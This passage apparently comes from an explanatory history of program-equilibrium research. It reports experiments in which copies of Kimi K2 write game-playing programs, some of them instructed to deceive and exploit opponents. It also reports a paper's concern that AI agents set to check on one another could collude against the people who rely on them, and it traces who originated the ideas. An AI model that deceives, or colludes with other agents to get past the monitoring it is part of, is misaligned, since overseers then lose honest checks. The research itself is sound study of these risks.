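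They then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other, and let them revise the programs nine times. Before each revision, each copy could see its opponent's previous program and the results so far. They told some copies to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. The copies told to deceive tried to exploit others most often but did not substantially outscore their opponents.

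Programs from the first round of the contest examined the opponent's code most. Later programs relied more on the history of play, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and closer to tit-for-tat. Each match between two programs lasted ten rounds, so they could reward and punish each other without reading any code. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether language models would find a program equilibrium in a single-round game, where a program can respond to its opponent only by reading the opponent's code.

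Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which instructions would spread if successful types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of non-deceptive models was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over. They call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but their test is much weaker than Tennenholtz's because it compares only three sets of instructions rather than every program a player could submit.

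Duclaux and colleagues worried that if developers use AI agents to check on one another, two agents that cooperate may be colluding against the people who rely on them. Real agents also rarely see each other's complete code, so the paper gives each program only the probabilities of facing each possible opponent, which puts it in much the same position as Gauthier's translucent people.

They prove that such partial knowledge is useless when each player submits a single program and can always replace it with another that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. Only the Nash equilibria of the base game then remain, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

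They then simulated populations of eight programs and varied how much of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity the signals removed. A program cooperated if it was likely enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with under full information. With the required likelihood set at 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. These figures depend on the choice of programs and signals, but the sudden change also appeared at other required likelihoods.

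With full information, every simulated population also ended in cooperation, usually with a mixture of DUPOC, unconditional cooperators and a version of tit-for-tat. A LessWrong commenter had warned in 2013 that unconditional cooperators could spread by chance among FairBots, and that defectors could then invade. The simulations do not test this, because a program spreads in them only if it earns more than average.

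### How these authors tell the origin

Most researchers who use both lines of work are in the field that developed around cooperative AI. Oesterheld, Cooper and Vincent Conitzer were at Carnegie Mellon University, and Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell were at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Both groups took the game and its equilibrium from the academic papers. They took the requirement that programs respond to behaviour largely from the modal-agent papers.

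Papers since 2014 differ on who started this work. Critch and colleagues begin with Tennenholtz and credit LaVictoire and colleagues with proposing the use of Löb's theorem. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner write that Rubinstein and Tennenholtz first characterised program games formally. Duclaux and colleagues say that Tennenholtz introduced the setting, and they call the self-recognising program "Tennenholtz's CliqueBot". They also took some of their programs from the 2013 LessWrong tournament and cite the forum as the source.

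Oesterheld traces the idea back furthest. He told Filan that someone first proposed the setting in "1984 or something like that" and that others reinvented it about three times, and he named McAfee as an early author. The three reinventions are presumably those of J. V. Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz, whom his papers list after McAfee. If so, Rubinstein should not count, since he said that his presentation followed J. V. Howard's. Slepnev's 2009 rediscovery, which appeared on a forum rather than in a paper, would bring the count back to three.

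Filan asked whether Hofstadter's argument for cooperating with one's copies had inspired the first programs, and Oesterheld did not know. J. V. Howard's paper shows that he wrote his program to make Rapoport's earlier version of that argument precise. McAfee's motive is still unknown.

Oesterheld also did not know how the modal-agent authors had thought of using Löb's theorem. Filan guessed that they were already thinking about it because of a different problem, how a program can trust a successor that it writes. Judging by the forum's records, the idea came from Slepnev's posts of 2010, which built on Nesov's work. Oesterheld's 2022 note had already traced FairBot to unpublished work by Slepnev.
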